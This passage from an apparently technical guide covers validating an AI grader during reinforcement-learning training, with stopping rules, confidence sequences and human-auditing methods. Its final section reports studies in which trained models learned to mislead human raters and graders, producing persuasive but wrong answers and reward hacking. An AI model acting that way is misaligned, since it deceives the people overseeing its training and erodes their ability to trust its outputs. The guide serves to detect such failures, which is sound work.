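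The grader needs to meet the same standard on new strata as on old ones. If answers over 600 words grow from 1% of outputs to 30%, the original labels provide almost no evidence of how well the grader scores them. The team should label 200 of these answers and apply the gate before the run goes much further.

The team should write its stopping rules in advance, as it did with the gate. It might pause training if:

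- the human pass rate has fallen below its starting level while the reward has risen;
- the evidence shows a false-positive rate above 30% in any stratum;
- a new kind of output exceeds 10% of rollouts and has not passed the gate.

The rules should also specify what happens next. A sensible default is to return to the last checkpoint that passed, repair the grader, and repeat the pilot and the gate.

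The first two rules stop training only if there is evidence of harm. The original gate was stricter because it required evidence that the grader was good enough, which small checks can't provide. The team should therefore also schedule at least one repeat of the full validation, for example at step 250, with 200 fresh labels per stratum and the original thresholds.

### Changes that void a pass

Some changes end a pass immediately, without waiting for the next check:

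- A new version of the grader. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so the team should fix the exact version if it can.
- A change to the grader's prompt, rubric, pass mark or number of votes.
- A new mix of tasks, including harder prompts or another language.
- A different starting policy, or new settings for the same one, such as a longer length limit.

If a provider forces the team to change grader versions, the team can first run the new grader on the stored outputs that people have already labelled. This is a fair test as long as nobody chose or adjusted the new version using those labels. It covers only old outputs, so the team still needs human labels for outputs from the current policy.

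### Repeated looks

Every check is another chance for a false alarm. If a team runs ten independent tests at the 5% level on a grader that is fine, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Pooling the labels from all the checks so far lowers this chance because the tests then share data, but the chance still rises with each check.

If the team knows how many checks it will make, it can divide the 5% among them, as it would when testing several graders. With ten checks, each one needs stronger evidence than a single check would. The calculation no longer holds if the team adds an eleventh check because the tenth looked worrying.

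A 95% confidence sequence lets the team check the results after every label and stop whenever it likes. It is a series of intervals, updated as labels arrive, and the probability that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance.

One way to build such a guarantee is to imagine a bet. To test whether the false-positive rate in a stratum is at most 30%, start with a stake of 1 and update it for each output that people fail:

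- if the grader passes the output, multiply the stake by 1.7;
- if the grader fails it, multiply the stake by 0.7.

At a rate of 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, so the bet breaks even on average. At a lower rate, it loses on average. A fair or losing bet has at most a 5% chance of multiplying its stake by 20, however long it runs, so the team can raise the alarm as soon as the stake reaches 20. To get a confidence sequence, the team would run a similar bet against every possible rate and keep the rates whose bets have not reached 20.

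If the true rate were 52.5%, as in the pilot's outputs, this alarm would typically go off after about 27 bad outputs. People fail 40% of the answers in D, so finding 27 bad outputs would take about 70 labels. At 15 labels per check, that would take almost five checks, which is too slow for a shortcut that spreads in 100 steps. The team should put more of its labels into D.

The alarm remains valid while the policy changes, because it tests whether the false-positive rate has stayed at or below 30% throughout. But it is slow to detect a rise that follows a period with a low rate. After 40 bad outputs at a rate of 15%, the stake would have shrunk to about 0.0001, and a later jump to 52.5% would take another 109 bad outputs to detect. Splitting the stake into ten parts and starting a new bet with one part at each check avoids most of this delay. A bet that starts when the rate jumps has to grow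 from 0.1 to 20, which takes about 49 bad outputs.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a more efficient confidence sequence. Model judges score every item, and the method uses past labels to learn which items' human verdicts are hardest to predict. It sends those items to people more often and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In simulations, choosing items by how much the judges disagreed worked worse than choosing at random.

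The method was tested on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where a DeepSeek model agreed with people about 62% of the time. Estimating that rate with a confidence sequence 0.10 wide took about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. A width of 0.07 took about 1,970 labels. An ordinary confidence interval from a simple random sample reaches a width of 0.10 with about 360 labels, so being able to check the result at any time more than doubles the labels needed, even with this method. Few teams could collect that many labels in every stratum.

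Gao and colleagues assume that the outputs come from an unchanging population and that the human labels are correct. A policy in training violates the first assumption because its outputs change, so the agreement rate on them has no single true value to estimate. The method suits a pause in training, when the team can sample as many outputs as it needs from one checkpoint.

Research on deployed models deals more directly with change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses confidence sequences to raise an alarm only when a shift in the data makes errors significantly more common. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average error since monitoring began has risen too far above its original level. This average responds slowly to a late jump in errors, so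 a team adapting the approach to training should restart the average at some checkpoints.

### When the policy misleads the raters

Every check so far works only if people can still tell good answers from bad ones. If training makes bad answers more convincing to both people and the grader, the grader's agreement with human labels can rise even as the answers get worse.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with paid raters. The raters had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long story and ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the model had produced it before or after training. The false-positive rates below are the raters' rates on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

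| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers became more persuasive but hardly more correct. However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious faults in the training setup. The reward models for the story task never received the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The policy received such a short extract that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it.

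Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer policy, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so the cuts explain only part of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or the other two settings. The rater measurements are still evidence that trained answers can fool hurried people, but weak evidence that normal training has this effect. A reward model without access to the story would probably have failed a check against careful human verdicts before training.

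Newer work supports parts of the concern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human preferences raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%, while vague wording, empty rhetoric and other misleading language became more common. That result does not measure how many errors raters missed. Replacing the raters with models would not solve the problem. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, even the strictest automated judge approved nearly half of the answers that experts agreed were failures.

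Expert review catches some of a grader's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They rarely changed their own ratings, even for assessments with planted errors. The experts saw the judge's verdicts, so they may have caught fewer errors than raters who work without seeing a verdict.

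A catch rate near 50% would distort the figures in the worked example. In stratum D, the grader wrongly passes 42 of the 80 bad answers. If people also missed half of those 42, the measured false-positive rate would fall from 52.5% to 36%, and agreement would rise from 78% to 88.5%.

There is little direct evidence on how much slower review helps. The time limit probably mattered in the story task, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes. At each check, the medical team could measure the effect on its own raters by having a specialist with reference books and no time limit relabel 20 answers that the ordinary raters passed, mixed with answers from before training. If the specialist overturns 5% of the early answers and 20% of the recent ones, the ordinary labels are getting less reliable, and the team should use the specialist's verdicts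 to decide whether to continue training.

The team can also insert known errors, such as a tenfold overdose in an otherwise good answer, and record how many the raters catch. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than those a policy has learned to hide, so a high catch rate is only mildly reassuring. If the raters miss many of them, the team has reason to give them more time or better references before relying on the next check.
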